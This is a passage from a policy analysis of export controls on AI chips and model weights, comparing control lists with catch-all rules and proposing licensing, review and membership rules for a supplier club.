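A four-month lag can still matter, because software companies could use the time to fix flaws that a new model is good at finding. The average may also hide larger gaps, since an open model that matches a closed one on general tests could still be much worse at designing a pathogen. The lag could grow, too, if the companies that publish the strongest open models stop doing so. These are reasons to briefly delay models that testers have found dangerous in a specific way, but not to keep a lasting control on every model above a training total, especially when that total becomes easier to beat each year.

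Weight controls can also protect against theft. This use doesn't depend on the lag in the same way, because someone who steals a closed model gets its abilities at once. A rule can require developers and data centres to guard the weights properly, and a club could set such security standards without denying any buyer services that run on the model.

### How a catch-all control works

Because any list will have gaps, most exporting governments add a catch-all. An exporter that wants to ship an unlisted item goes through these steps:

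1. It checks whether its government has warned it about the item, the buyer or the destination. If so, it needs a licence, even if the order looks harmless.
2. It considers what it knows itself. A buyer may refuse to say what the chips are for, or may give a freight company's warehouse as the final address.
3. If it knows of a dangerous use, it must report the order to the authorities or apply for a licence, depending on the country.
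4. Officials approve the sale or refuse it. In some systems they can also decide that it needs no licence.

An exporter that receives an official warning only has to obey it, because officials have already identified the danger. When the law relies on what the exporter knows, the exporter has to judge the buyer itself, and may face prosecution if officials later decide that it ignored signs of danger. Under US regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that a circumstance is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate effort not to find out, so a company cannot protect itself by asking no questions.

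| | Australia Group guidelines | EU regulation of 2021 | US regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Chemical and biological weapons | Those weapons, nuclear weapons and their missiles, military uses in embargoed countries, and surveillance tools for repression | Weapons uses and many others, including supercomputers in China and large-scale computing for Chinese companies |
| If officials warn the exporter | It needs a licence | It needs a licence | It needs a licence |
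| If the exporter knows of the use | It tells the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence | The same, and member states may extend the duty to suspicion | It needs a licence before it ships |
| Goods already abroad | Left to each member | Mostly outside the rule | Covers resale and transfer in foreign countries |

The Australia Group's catch-all control is the easiest to reconcile with a treaty, because the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both forbid the uses it covers. Under the EU's version, an exporter reports what it knows and the authorities decide, so the company doesn't have to guess the legal answer. The American version is the broadest, and BIS has repeatedly widened it for AI.

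In May 2025, as it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies about letting Chinese AI developers train or run models on American chips. According to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foreign companies could be put on the Entity List, which bars them from buying American goods without a licence, even if they had broken no export rule. The warning applied, for example, to a company that trained models for a Chinese customer if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data centre in a third country could lose its supply of chips this way.

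Another document, published a year later, answered exporters' question about whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to sell listed chips to companies headquartered in China, even for delivery elsewhere. They asked because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement to another paragraph of the regulations, and BIS had then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

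BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) replied that it had not. The agency released the guidance on Sunday 31 May, a rare weekend release according to Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance also told legitimate data centre operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using chips they already had.

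The rule of November 2026 has a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and it also covers companies that rent chips instead of buying them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that listed chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work count as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the exact figure is just under 758.

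This rule combines the two methods. It covers listed chips above a set quantity, and its application also depends on what the exporter knows about the final user. The rule's embargoed group includes smaller countries such as Haiti, Cambodia and Lebanon, where few companies are likely to rent 758 H100s. Without a minimum quantity, the knowledge test would have made every cloud company investigate customers there.

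The burden on exporters is still heavy. They must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to explain its checks, the refusal is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping, according to the National Law Review. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it more strongly, advising suppliers that the rule presumes they know of a prohibited use. The control also covers chips already installed. If the island bought its 2,000 H100s and later rented 800 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary, it would need permission from Washington, even though the chips would stay in its own building.

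### How a letter stopped the H20

Nvidia's H20 chip fell outside the thresholds on the US control list. Nvidia sold it in China from 2024, and by the spring of 2025 had large stocks and orders that suited no other market. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, which the company disclosed to investors six days later. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. AMD, which had received a similar demand for one of its chips, warned of losses of up to $800 million.

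Officials had a technical case. The list measured how fast a chip does arithmetic, and the H20 was slow at it. But running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, and the H20 could fetch about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350. BIS already controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory to China under another paragraph of the list, 3A090.c, but that paragraph excludes memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. Chinese buyers could therefore get memory inside an H20 that they could not buy by itself.

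Nvidia complained that it had been treated unfairly. It had designed a product to meet the published limits and spent billions of dollars manufacturing it before the government changed the rule by private letter. The letter also set limits by reference to one product. Competitors could learn of those limits only because American securities law required Nvidia to disclose them to its shareholders, and they would still have had to work out what "combination" meant.

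Both sides had a point, and much of the fault lies with the list. BIS had known since the A800 that Nvidia would design chips to fit the rules, and the H20 was on sale for more than a year before the letter. Publishing a limit on memory bandwidth in 2024 would have had the same effect on later sales and cost Nvidia far less. A letter is faster, which matters when officials have just learned of a danger, but in this case BIS had time to revise the list.

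Later decisions also weakened the security argument. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences for the H20, and in August it agreed to take a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case review to the H200, which has 6.7 times the TPP and faster memory. New intelligence or a change of strategy may have prompted each decision. But because the original reasons were in a private letter, buyers elsewhere could not check whether the danger had passed or the price had become acceptable.

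### Lists and catch-alls compared

A list covers only what its drafters thought to measure, and the H20 shows how much they can miss. It also ignores the buyer's purpose, so it burdens a hospital that wants twenty H100s as much as a weapons laboratory that wants the same number. A catch-all can reach any chip or model, including ones invented after the rule was written, but it works only when someone knows of the danger. A smuggler with a clean shell company and convincing papers will pass a knowledge test, whereas a list requires a licence application whatever the exporter believes. A list is probably the more effective control for chips, because buyers can hide their purpose fairly easily and officials can count the product.

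Lists are more predictable than catch-alls, since a buyer can calculate a chip's TPP in a few minutes before ordering. They become less predictable when governments change the surrounding rules as often as Washington has. The confusion before the May 2026 guidance was about which paragraph of the list rules still applied to a listed chip. Under the January 2026 policy, BIS can also revoke a testing laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", which suspends case-by-case review for exporters that use it until they find another. Catch-alls are harder to predict even when the rules stay the same, because whether they apply depends on what an exporter suspects or what a government has learned in secret.

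Both listed thresholds and catch-all controls can burden small buyers. BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That may be right for the form, but an application for H200s must also include American sales data and the buyer's security arrangements, and a laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States. This is much more work per chip for a university that wants 50 than for a large cloud company that wants 50,000. Under a catch-all, the university may have no paperwork, or it may find no one willing to sell to it, because a company that earns $1 million from an order has little reason to risk prosecution over it.

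Lists also fit a promise of access better than catch-all controls do. A treaty can give parties a right to a licence for a listed chip once they meet published conditions, and an arbitrator can check whether they met them. That right means little if the exporting government can block any item by letter. Club members could use a catch-all to impose, one buyer at a time, the extra conditions that the treaty's parties had refused to approve. But no government will promise to supply a buyer it has good reason to think is building a weapon, and a list alone gives it no lawful way to refuse an unlisted chip. Few exporters would probably sign an access clause without some catch-all.

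### Testing a combined rule

A club could keep the list short, exempt small quantities and limit the catch-all to uses that it names in advance. A model rule might read:

> Members shall list only data centre chips above the current limits for TPP and memory bandwidth, and shall reset those limits every year. A treaty party may install up to 12 million TPP at any one site, or group of linked sites, without a licence if it registers the chips. A member may block an unlisted or exempt export only if it has evidence that the chips will serve a banned weapon, an attack on essential services or an unregistered site. It must give the exporter and the buyer its reasons in writing. The block lapses after six months unless the members amend the list or the Agency confirms the evidence.

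A memory limit of 3,500 gigabytes per second would have put the H20 on the list from the start, and Nvidia would have known that before making any. If the members had overlooked memory, a letter could have stopped the chip only if the evidence pointed to a weapons programme or another named use. The risk that it might end up in a supercomputer would not have been enough, because weather services also run supercomputers. American officials would probably dislike this rule for that reason. They would still have had the annual reset before most of the H20's sales, which came more than a year after it was designed.

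The island's order comes to 31.7 million TPP. The island could install 757 chips immediately, enough to begin reading scans and forecasting storms, and would need a licence for the other 1,243. That is much better than waiting for a decision on all 2,000. But 757 H100s running as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips could repeat the final training run of V3 in about five months. The island would gain little by doing that, since DeepSeek has published V3's weights. The worry is that if the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, the same chips could in two years match a run that needs about 6,800 chips today.

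The members could respond by cutting the exemption every year, but chips that buyers had installed lawfully would then need a licence. Lowering it only for new orders would be fairer. Inspectors could visit registered sites more often as the chips became more capable. Even so, the exemption would have to fall faster than a hospital's need for compute probably will, and eventually a treaty party would be right to complain that it no longer covered ordinary uses.

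Someone could also try to split a large purchase among many small buyers. Twenty buyers with 700 chips each would stay within the exemption and hold 14,000 between them. The rule counts linked sites together, so it would catch buyers that connected their data centres by cable. If the buyers instead registered their chips separately and then shipped them all to a single hidden building, the rule would not catch them until an inspector found a registered site empty. Inspecting a sample of exempt sites within weeks of delivery would limit the damage. The club could also restrict the exemption to parties whose registers had been accurate in the past, but a new party would have no record and would need a smaller starting allowance.

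The short list would not include any model with published weights. It could include closed models for as long as tests showed a specific danger that no open model shared, which on current trends might be a few months. The controls on named uses would still cover every model, so a company that knew its customer was a nerve agent programme would need a licence to supply any model, even one with public weights.

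The rule works for small buyers only if it also protects sellers. A company that fears prosecution will refuse to sell the 757 exempt chips as readily as the other 1,243. The members could give a seller a legal defence if it had checked the register and the buyer's certificate of compliance, kept the records and received no warning. This would let some dishonest buyers get chips that a more suspicious seller would have refused them. Without the defence, the island might find no seller, even though the treaty entitles it to the chips and the club's rules exempt them.

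## Publishing the criteria and deciding licence applications

An official still has to approve or refuse any order above the exemption. The island can work out from the club's published limits that its other 1,243 chips need a licence, but not what would persuade an official to grant one.

Supplier clubs use listing factors to decide which items to control and licensing factors to decide whether to approve a particular export. Members apply the listing factors together, but each government applies the licensing factors alone. Every listed item is dangerous in some hands, so an official who refuses a sale only because the item is listed has not considered the buyer.

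### Why an item is on the list

The Australia Group publishes four questions that its members ask when they add, change or remove an entry:

1. Has anyone used, made or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons?
2. Does the item have significant potential for such use?
3. Would controlling it hinder the spread, production or use of these weapons?
4. Would the control be reasonably practical to run and enforce, in economic and administrative terms?

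The group calls these factors "not prescriptive, restrictive or exhaustive", so members may list an item for some other reason. Brockmann still sees value in publishing them, because governments outside the group can anticipate new entries and cite the factors when they object to existing ones.

An AI club could ask the same questions about the dangers its treaty names. The third would keep models with published weights off its list. But none of the four covers what peaceful users would lose. The fourth is about the cost of running the control, which falls on governments and exporters, not on a hospital waiting for its chips. The Australia Group does consider the effect on normal trade when deciding on licensing measures, according to an account on the World Trade Organization's website. An AI club working beside an access clause should also consider that effect when deciding what to list,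 and publish an estimate of how many civilian buyers each new entry would affect.

### Why officials refuse a licence

Under the Australia Group guidelines, officials who assess an application take eight factors into account:

- any evidence that the parties to the sale have been involved in weapons proliferation, terrorism or illegal buying;
- the capabilities and aims of the recipient state's chemical and biological activities;
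- whether the stated use makes sense, and how much the goods could add to a weapons programme;
- the role of distributors and brokers, and whether their assurances are credible;
- whether a government has refused the end user before, whether the end user has diverted goods, and whether it can store them securely;
- the quality of export controls in the recipient state and in any country on the way;
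- the relevant treaties, including the two weapons conventions;
- the risk that terrorists will get the goods.

A university can improve its locks and choose an honest distributor, but it cannot change its country's export law or what its government's laboratories do. The guidelines do not weight their criteria, so a buyer cannot tell whether its country's clean treaty record outweighs a weak customs service. Members may also add conditions and restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy" if their treaty obligations allow it. Officials must rely on "persuasive information", but the decision remains the government's "sole and sovereign judgment". A refused buyer would therefore find it very hard to show that a member had departed from the guidelines.

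National law can make the factors firmer. After the group revised its guidelines in June 2002, BIS amended the US regulations to match, adding licensing factors and clarifying when it would refuse an application.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses similar factors for dual-use goods. The first factor in its guidelines (IAEA, *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea*, 2016) is whether the buyer's country has joined a non-proliferation treaty and put all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. The supplier should also obtain a statement of where and how the buyer will use the goods, and a promise not to use them for nuclear explosives or in uninspected plants.

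For uranium enrichment technology, the group comes closer to a test that a buyer could pass. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) require the recipient to comply fully with the NPT, follow the group's guidelines, report on its export controls to the UN and meet standards for safety and physical protection, among other conditions. Members agree that their special arrangements for enrichment may not take away the rights of "eligible" states, meaning those that meet the criteria. Eligibility does not guarantee a sale, because suppliers may consider other factors at their discretion. Even so, if exporters can publish detailed criteria for technology that can make bomb material, they can probably do so for AI chips.

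### How one refusal spreads

Members coordinate their separate decisions through denial notifications, confidential notices that a government sends to the others when it refuses a licence. Under the Australia Group's no-undercut rule, a member may license an export "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused only after consulting that member. Essentially identical means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance going to the same consignee, the organisation that receives the goods. The duty to consult ends when the refusal expires or the refusing government withdraws it.

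The rule requires only consultation, so the second government can still approve the sale. It does not apply to refusals under catch-all controls, although members are encouraged to share information about them. If an AI club copied that exemption, a member that blocked exports of a chip like the H20 by letter could not count on the others to consult it before approving sales of a similar chip.

A consultation can easily end in a second refusal. Suppose Japan refuses to license 500 chips for a university because it suspects that one of its laboratories works for a foreign army. A month later a South Korean company applies to sell the university the same chips. South Korean officials ask Japan, which confirms that it suspects the laboratory but will not reveal its source. If they approve the sale and the chips turn up in a weapons laboratory, they will have ignored a warning. If they refuse,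 the harm falls mainly on a university in another country. They would probably refuse and send out their own notification.

The two refusals can then affect other purchases. An earlier refusal is one of the Australia Group's licensing factors, so it counts against the end user even when the new order is for something else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group applies a similar idea to countries. Its members should be especially restrained in selling sensitive nuclear technology to a state if more than one member has an active dual-use denial notification against entities in that state. Two members' refusals to sell machine tools to a company could therefore make it harder for its country to buy an enrichment plant.

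Officials may also mistake a copied refusal for fresh evidence. Suppose each government would wrongly refuse one honest buyer in ten. Two governments that judged independently would both refuse only one honest buyer in a hundred, but if the second always copied the first, both would refuse one in ten. Officials in a third country who saw two refusal notices would need to know whether the second government had any evidence of its own.

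The university may never find out how this happened. The exporter normally applies for the licence and receives the decision, and it may be told only that there is a risk of diversion. The South Korean company has no reason to know about Japan's refusal, so the university cannot ask Japan to reconsider. If Japan withdraws its notification, nobody has to tell the university that it can try again.

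American exporters get more information. BIS normally warns an applicant that it intends to refuse a licence and gives its reasons as far as national security allows. The applicant then has 20 days to reply. This procedure doesn't extend to the foreign buyer, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary court review.

### What the clubs publish and what they keep secret

Outsiders can read the clubs' rules but see very little of how members apply them.

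| | Australia Group | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Control lists and licensing factors | Public | Public |
| Explanation of list changes | Public listing factors | A short public explanation of each change |
| Guidance on running the controls | Mainly a handbook to the lists, which the United States produces | A large set of public documents on national practice |
| Yearly statement | The chair issues one after each plenary | Members have several times failed to agree on one since 2022 |
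| Individual refusals | Members share them in confidence | Members share them with one another |
| Totals of approvals and refusals | None in its public account of its impact | The group does not collect them |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also publishes a long account of its origins, structure and role. The latest revision is in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Maletta and colleagues accept that the group needs confidentiality when members discuss smuggling attempts and court cases, but add that outsiders will expect openness from a small group that encourages everyone else to adopt its lists.

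Governments give three main reasons for keeping licensing decisions secret, and each justifies less secrecy than the clubs now practise.

The best reason for secrecy about refusals is to protect intelligence sources. A refusal letter that mentioned a meeting only four people attended could put one of them in danger. A front company that learned why officials suspected it could close and reopen under another name. But many refusals probably rest on ordinary facts, such as a missing end-user statement or a building without enough power for the equipment, which officials can disclose without exposing anyone. Protecting intelligence does not justify hiding yearly totals either, except where the numbers are so small that a reader could identify the case.

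Commercial confidentiality keeps a seller's customers, prices and products secret from competitors. The Australia Group requires new members to set up a denial notification system that protects this confidentiality. A buyer already knows what it ordered and from whom, so confidentiality is no reason to withhold the explanation of a licence decision from the buyer. Governments can also protect sellers by publishing totals a year late and combining figures for small countries. The European Union's combined figures on its members' licences, for example, have given more detail on export categories and destinations since January 2025.

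The fear of helping evaders is harder to assess because it depends on what the government publishes. Nvidia could design around a published speed limit because it controlled how fast its chips were. Publishing a licensing criterion doesn't necessarily help a smuggler in the same way. A smuggler who knows that a buyer needs a registered site with inspectors in it still has to produce the site and admit the inspectors. An end-user statement requires only a signature, so a club that relied on signed promises would have reason to worry about publishing its criteria. Tax authorities, which face the same problem, publish the tax rules but not how they choose which returns to audit. An AI club could likewise publish what a buyer must do and keep secret which shipping routes and shell companies it is watching.

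### A licensing rule for an AI club

The access clause suggested earlier gives a treaty party with a current certificate of compliance the right to a licence for chips at inspected sites. Licensing officers would still need instructions for individual orders. A club could adopt a rule like this:

> A member shall approve an export of listed chips to a certified Party within 30 days if the chips will go to a registered site, the quantity fits the declared use, the site can protect the chips and any model weights from theft, and there is no evidence that the buyer or an intermediary has diverted chips. A member that suspects diversion may take up to 60 more days while it gives its evidence to the Agency. A member that refuses shall tell the exporter and the buyer in writing which criterion was not met, whether it relied on another member's refusal, and what would change the decision. A refusal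 expires after one year unless the member renews it on current evidence. The buyer may ask a review panel to examine a refusal or a missed deadline.

Each criterion concerns diversion or theft, which the treaty would aim to prevent. A member could not refuse a sale to protect its technological lead, or approve one because the buyer had paid a tariff. But the tests of quantity and site security go beyond the certificate, so the treaty's parties would have to approve them before the club could apply them.

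Under the presumption of approval, an official needs evidence to refuse a licence, so a vague suspicion about the buyer is not enough. The Australia Group's guidelines list eight open-ended factors, and an official can usually find support for such a suspicion among them.

A deadline is only useful if officials cannot pause it whenever they like. *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications*, an older guide from two US licensing offices, advised exporters to supply everything at the start because regulations limited the processing time. US regulations have long required officials to decide an application or send it to the President within 90 days. But some waiting time, such as time spent waiting for a foreign government's assurances, does not count towards the limit, so a case can stay open much longer. An AI club could allow one pause of up to 15 days for questions.

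The club would also have to decide what happens if officials miss the deadline. If applications were then approved automatically, an overworked office might refuse every difficult case on the last day to be safe. The club would probably do better to treat silence as a refusal without reasons, which the buyer could take straight to the review panel.

Refusals would expire after a year because evidence about a laboratory goes out of date. EU members must already review each refusal within three years and then revoke, amend or renew it. An AI club could use a shorter period because a two-year-old refusal may concern chips that nobody wants any more. A smuggler might wait out the year, so members should be able to renew a refusal after checking that the old evidence still holds.

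Each year the club would publish, for every destination, the number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals, the typical waiting time, and how many refusals the panel sent back. It would include withdrawals because officials can advise an exporter to drop a request instead of formally refusing it.

Suppose that in one year members approved 19 of 20 applications from allied countries and 14 of 20 from others. If officials had refused seven of the forty applications at random, the split would be at least that uneven about once in eleven tries. That gap would justify asking questions, but it would not prove a double standard. A country that sends three applications a year would need many years of data to show a pattern, so its best protection would be the review of individual cases.

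The review panel could have three people with security clearance: one from a club member other than the refusing state, one from a treaty party outside the club, and a chair chosen by the Agency. They would read the secret evidence and give the buyer a summary. Within 30 days they would uphold the refusal or send it back for a new decision. They could not issue a licence, because only a government can do that under its own law. If the government still refused, the buyer's state could go to arbitration under the treaty.

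### A university consortium applies

Suppose six universities in a certified treaty party plan a shared computing centre for climate, medical and language research. They order 4,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, from a server company in a club member. The order totals about 63 million TPP, more than five times the exemption. The consortium can register and install 757 chips without a licence, so the server company applies for a licence to export the other 3,243.

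Officials first check whether the site can power the chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts at full load, so 4,000 of them need up to 2.8 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. If the building has only a two-megawatt connection, the official should ask where the other chips will go. There may be an innocent explanation, since universities often order equipment before the electricity company has finished its work. The consortium could show a contract for a larger connection or take the chips in stages.

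It is harder to judge whether the quantity fits the use. If 4,000 H100s ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips, they could repeat the final training run of its V3 model in about a month, and an official may doubt that climate researchers need so many. The consortium replies that 300 research groups will share the centre, or about 13 chips each. Both are right, because the same centre can serve 300 groups in June and train one large model in July. Officials can use the criterion to spot an absurdly large order, but not to tell how the chips will be used after delivery. Inspectors would have to check that from the usage records.

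Then the official finds a denial notification. Eight months earlier, another member refused to let one of the six universities buy 50 chips because a laboratory there worked with a foreign military institute. Under the Australia Group's wording, the consortium is arguably a different consignee, so the official has no duty to consult the other government. But the refused university is still an end user, so the official could hold the refusal against all six universities without asking whether the laboratory still works with the institute. An AI club should require consultation whenever an official intends to rely on another member's refusal, whatever the item or consignee. If the other government did not reply within ten working days, the official would have to disregard the refusal.

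The other government might reply that the cooperation has ended and withdraw its notification. The consortium would then get its licence within the first 30 days. If the licensing government still suspected the laboratory, it could take the extra 60 days and pass the evidence to the Agency, whose inspectors would visit the university. If they found no sign of diversion, the presumption would apply and the consortium would get its licence by day 90.

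The difficult case is one in which inspectors find nothing but the government remains convinced by a secret report. Suppose it refuses. Its letter identifies the diversion criterion, discloses that it relied on another member's refusal, and suggests that the consortium apply again without the sixth university. The consortium has several options:

- It can reapply as five universities, which may take only another 30 days.
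- It can ask for a review, which takes 30 days and keeps all six universities in the project.
- Its government can go to arbitration under the access clause, which is slower.
- It can install the 757 exempt chips and rent more computing time while it waits.
- It can try a seller in another member state, where officials will see the refusal, or one outside the club.

Reapplying without the sixth university is the quickest way for the other five to get the chips, but it may be unfair to the sixth. Defending it would delay them by months, so they would be tempted to drop it even if the suspicion were false. Governments could use this pressure to obtain concessions that the treaty's parties had never approved. To discourage this, the panel should review the evidence against the excluded university even if the other five have already bought their chips.

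The procedure could also fail because a server company that fears prosecution may not apply at all, leaving no refusal to review or count. The club could let the buyer ask a member government for an advance decision on the site, quantity and use. Any exporter in that government's country could then rely on the decision for a year, which would remove much of the company's risk.

After a review, the government might refuse again for a different reason. The rule should require it to give all its reasons in the first letter, except for evidence it obtains later. The consortium also depends on its own government to bring a case. A government that wants a trade agreement with the exporting country may decide that 3,243 chips are not worth a dispute. A treaty could let buyers bring arbitration themselves, as investment treaties let foreign companies sue host governments, but many states dislike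 those treaties and might refuse the same arrangement for chips.

Even a successful appeal may come too late. If an application takes the full 90 days, a 30-day review and another 30 days for a new decision bring the total to five months. By then the server company may have sold the chips to someone else. If the original chips are no longer available, the club could require a member that loses a review to let the exporter fill the order with newer chips of the same total TPP.

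### Would the rule bind suppliers too tightly?

An exporting government could object that no list of criteria can anticipate every danger. For example, an official may learn that a buyer that passes every published test has secretly agreed to hand over the data centre after a coup. The existing clubs deal with this by keeping their factors open-ended, which leaves governments free to decide but gives buyers nothing to rely on.

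A club could instead keep a closed list of criteria and add an override. A minister, not a licensing officer, could block a sale that met every criterion for up to six months, but would have to give the review panel reasons. If the panel found no serious danger, the exporting government would compensate the buyer. This rule would cost the government little in a real emergency but make the override an expensive way to protect its own companies' sales.

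Some governments, probably including the United States, would still refuse to let outsiders review a security decision. A club that needed chips from those countries' companies might have to accept published criteria and written reasons without the panel. Buyers would be better off than now, because they would learn about the earlier refusal and know what to correct, but they would still have no remedy if the reasons were false.

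The club should therefore publish how often each member uses the override, alongside its refusals. If one exporter used it on a tenth of applications from certified parties while the others hardly used it, the buyers' governments could ask for an explanation at the treaty's next conference.

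## Who joins the club and how it answers to the treaty's members

A government that dislikes a club's decisions could try to join and help make them. Joining the Australia Group takes a formal application and the consent of all 43 participants. Under the same rules, the imaginary island would be refused however good its export laws were, because it only buys chips and the Group admits only states that supply listed goods or pass them on.

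### How a state joins the Australia Group

The Australia Group's *Membership* page sets out the procedure:

1. The government sends the chair a note expressing interest.
2. The members decide whether to consider an application.
3. The chair asks for a formal application that describes the country's export control laws and policies.
4. The members examine it and question the applicant, directly or through the chair.
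5. When the chair judges that they have finished, they decide by consensus.

At the second step, according to Brockmann, the members use a silence procedure, so the process continues unless a member objects in time. He says this saves a government from preparing a long application that the members are not ready to consider. It also lets a single member stop a candidate before it formally applies.

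An applicant must be a party "in good standing" to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. It must follow the Group's guidelines, license every item on its lists, punish violations, and be able to exchange confidential information and refusal notices. It must also be a "manufacturer, exporter or transshipper" of listed items. A transshipper is a country where foreign goods change ships or aircraft on their way elsewhere. The Group allows no exemptions from these criteria, but it can still reject a state that meets them all, because the published list is not exhaustive.

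Brockmann reads the supplier rule as a way to limit membership to states that would have to apply the controls in practice. That is reasonable up to a point, since a state with nothing to export would vote on other countries' sales but have no licences of its own to decide. But it also means that the states most likely to be refused goods never vote on the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly requires applicants to be able to supply listed items, though goods in transit count.

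If the transit rule were applied to AI chips, the island could qualify for membership by having a busy container port, because smugglers might send chips through it. Without the port it would have no seat, even though it would be a safer customer. Singapore and Malaysia would probably qualify because of the same trade that led Washington to require licences for them.

Brockmann also points out that "exporter" now covers countries that send know-how abroad, for example through joint research. An AI club could interpret the word the same way, so that a country with no chip factory would count as an exporter if its universities sent listed model weights to foreign partners.

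### Why so few states have joined

The Australia Group had 17 member states by the end of 1985 and 30 by 1996. Most of the later growth came as the European Union expanded. Since Croatia joined in 2007, the Group has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018. All 27 EU countries belong and make up nearly two thirds of the member states. No member is in Africa or South-East Asia.

The consensus rule makes admission difficult even for a popular candidate. If each of the 43 participants were 98 per cent likely to approve a state and decided independently, the state would get in only about 42 per cent of the time. Governments talk to one another and give way, so the true odds are probably better. But a new member gains a veto over every later decision, including who joins next, which gives existing members good reason to be cautious.

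Consensus is unlikely to be the only cause of the slowdown. By 2007 most of the countries that shared the founders' outlook were already members, and others may have seen little to gain.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has not admitted a new member since Serbia in 2013. India and Pakistan both applied in the same month of 2016. The United States supports India's application, but China objects that India has not joined the NPT. If India got in first, it could block Pakistan indefinitely. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* argues that the group should decide such cases on transparent technical criteria instead of geopolitical favouritism. Clear criteria would help an applicant prepare, but they wouldn't stop a rival from voting against it. An AI club could require any member that opposed an applicant to give written reasons, and could reject the applicant only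 if a third of the members agreed with those reasons.

If an AI club copied the Australia Group's treaty requirement, the United States could not join without first joining the AI treaty, and President Trump opposes global regulation of the technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was more flexible. Its *Participants* page dates France's membership to 1974, but France did not join the NPT until 1992. Argentina and Brazil also joined the group before they joined the treaty, though only by a year or two.

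An AI club could likewise admit the United States before it joined the treaty. Buyers would then face a large exporter that helped write the club's rules but owed them nothing under the treaty. The club could reduce that problem by making every member promise to apply the treaty's supply rules, whether or not it had joined the treaty.

### Adherents and what they get

Since 2014, a state outside the Australia Group has been able to become an adherent by notifying the chair that it will follow the group's guidelines and control lists. The members do not vote on the declaration or verify it. In June 2025 Brockmann counted one adherent to the Australia Group, four to the Missile Technology Control Regime and six to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Two more states have since adhered to the Australia Group, according to its chair's statement of June 2026.

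| Club | Member states | Last state to join | Adherents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 42, plus the EU | India, 2018 | Kazakhstan (2015), Albania and Montenegro (2025) |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | India, 2016 | Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Latvia |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Serbia, 2013 | Israel (2004), India, Pakistan and Namibia (2016), Jordan (2017), United Arab Emirates (2022) |

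Few governments have become adherents, though any government can do so by writing a letter. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership. Others think the chemical and biological conventions already require everything they need to do. The Australia Group promises adherents only "a broader range of information", though in practice it has also offered Kazakhstan briefings, regular contact with the chair and help with its controls. An adherent can become a member only if every existing member agrees. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere but had not done so by the middle of 2025.

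The states that do adhere often have another reason. Albania and Montenegro are candidates to join the European Union, whose export control list includes the Australia Group's, so they would have to adopt the lists anyway. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group consider earlier adherence, among other factors, when a state applies to join, according to the group's website. India and Pakistan adhered nine days apart in May 2016.

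Namibia, which mines uranium, adhered that December, and its cabinet decided to seek full membership almost nine years later. *Namibia to join Nuclear Suppliers Group* reports that the cabinet planned to send a delegation to lobby the group's chair and the head of the IAEA, although the IAEA head has no vote on membership.

Adherence is weak evidence of a government's opinion of the clubs. Kazakhstan belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and adheres to the other two in the table, yet it voted for all three of China's "peaceful uses" resolutions. Every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained. Kazakhstan's long border with China may have influenced its votes. But a government can consistently follow a list because it is useful and still object that other countries wrote it.

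An AI club that wanted adherents would have to offer them more. It could send them draft list changes, give them two months to comment, and publish its replies to their comments. It could also speed up their licences, since a country that controls its own re-exports is a safer buyer. These benefits would give the island a practical reason to adhere, even though the supplier rule would still deny it a vote.

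### A like-minded club or a broad one

Russia belongs to three of the four main clubs, all but the Australia Group, and those three show what happens when a member falls out with most of the others. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia used the consensus rule to block new control list entries. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that it also blocked public statements and the choice of chairs. In 2023 several countries volunteered to chair the missile and nuclear groups, but Russia would accept very few of them, and Brazil ended up chairing both at once.

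Russia reportedly blocked American proposals for the Wassenaar Arrangement to control certain quantum technologies. SIPRI finds that Russia's vetoes led a growing number of states to act outside the arrangement.

The broad clubs kept working on narrower matters, however. In 2023 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added processes for making heavy water to its list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) says members updated the lists again that year. Rival governments can apparently still agree on technical details when neither side gains much from a refusal, but that is unlikely to be the case for advanced chips.

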